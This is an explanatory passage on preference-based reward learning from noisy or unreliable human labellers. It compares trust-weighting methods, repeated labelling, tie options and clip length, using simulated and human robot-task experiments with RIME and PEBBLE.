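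These simulated experts suit the method because each has one fixed tendency, while real people may be reliable on some subjects and not others. The method assigned a trust value near zero or slightly above it to an expert who reversed answers only some of the time.

Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, a language-model method from Huang and colleagues, uses estimates of each annotator's reliability to infer the true labels. It also favours pairs on which people agree. Suppose one annotator who is right 90% of the time chooses A, and two who are each right 60% of the time choose B. If their errors are independent, the odds favour A by 4 to 1 (9 to 2.25), although B has more votes. Huang and colleagues report better results than widely used methods on language-model benchmarks.

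### When the dissenting expert is right

Hosseini and colleagues simulated an extreme case of experts sharing a mistake, in which three experts gave reversed answers and a fourth was reliable. Their method recovered the right reward in none of the 200 runs. It gave the reliable expert negative trust and used that expert's correct labels as evidence for the wrong reward. In simulations with ten experts, the result depended mainly on whether the reliable experts outnumbered those who reversed their answers.

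Real experts are more likely to disagree about a few things than about everything. Suppose the fourth expert agrees with the others except when the waiter's elbow passes close to the pan. The fourth expert's trust score then falls but stays positive. The method uses this score twice, in the formula and as a weight on the label, so an expert with half the highest trust has only about a quarter of the influence on the reward. As a result, the other three experts decide the pairs where the elbow comes close to the pan, even though the fourth expert's labels are most valuable there.

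A method that gives contested pairs less weight would do less damage here, because the three-to-one split would reduce the influence of both the wrong majority and the dissenter. But the reward model would still learn little about the elbow, and nobody could tell from the labels that the dissenter was right.

To find out, the researchers need some pairs whose correct answer they know from another source, such as accident counts in a simulator. If the fourth expert does best on those pairs, their dissent elsewhere deserves more weight. Hosseini and colleagues propose using this kind of outside evidence in future work.

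### Simpler remedies

Asking several people about each pair requires no assumptions about who makes mistakes, but on a fixed budget it means labeling fewer pairs. On a close pair, the majority vote of three people carries 2.25 times as much information as one label but costs three times as much. Keeping the three labels separate in the training data avoids the information loss from taking a majority vote.

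Collecting more labels can also help a lot when many of them are wrong. At a 30% error rate, doubling the number of labels raised RIME's return on the walker task from 493 to 741 and its success rate at pressing a button from 39% to 80%. At a 20% error rate, the return rose only from 806 to 894 and the success rate from 92% to 93%.

A "too close to call" option lets people avoid guessing. Cheng and colleagues simulated a labeller who marks small differences in return as ties and compared it with one who always picks the better clip. PEBBLE's average return on the four-legged robot was 743 with ties and 620 without, and it succeeded at hammering 53% of the time with ties and 37% without. Five runs are too few to confirm these differences. Neither labeller made mistakes, so the test doesn't show whether ties prevent them. People can also use the option well only if they know when they're missing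 something. A labeller who doesn't notice the elbow, for example, will call the waiter's two routes a tie and believe that's correct.

Longer clips could make small differences easier to see. Suppose one way of walking earns 0.004 more reward per step than another. Over 50 steps the gap is 0.2, and with β = 1 people choose the better clip 55% of the time. Over 200 steps the gap is 0.8, and they choose it 69% of the time. The improvement disappears if people judge a clip by its average quality instead of its total. Longer clips also take longer to watch and make it harder to tell which moment made the difference.

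### Tests with people

Most of these results come from simulated labellers, including all of Hosseini and colleagues' robot experiments. Mu and colleagues checked that people find S-EPOA's pairs easier, but they again did the labelling themselves, giving 20 labels per run. Rajaram and colleagues started with human labels, then added errors by computer and measured their effect.

Repeated labelling has had a more substantial test with people. In Metcalf and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, even the majority verdicts of fifty people didn't match error-free simulated labels late in training. Human studies have offered a tie option since Christiano and colleagues' work in 2017, but that doesn't show how much the option helps.

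In a small human test of RIME, five students with no background in robotics gave 100 labels to teach Hopper to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the labels contradicted a formula that experts had written for the task. Hopper still learned to do consecutive backflips with RIME, which clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

If those contradictions had been mistakes made at the same rate on every pair, the 100 labels would have carried about as much information as four error-free labels on close pairs. Learning a backflip from so little information seems unlikely, even with a good warm start. The students probably contradicted the formula mostly on pairs where the order hardly mattered, or because they had a reasonable idea of a backflip that differed from the formula. A simulated labeller with a uniform error rate of 40% would therefore be a poor model of these students.
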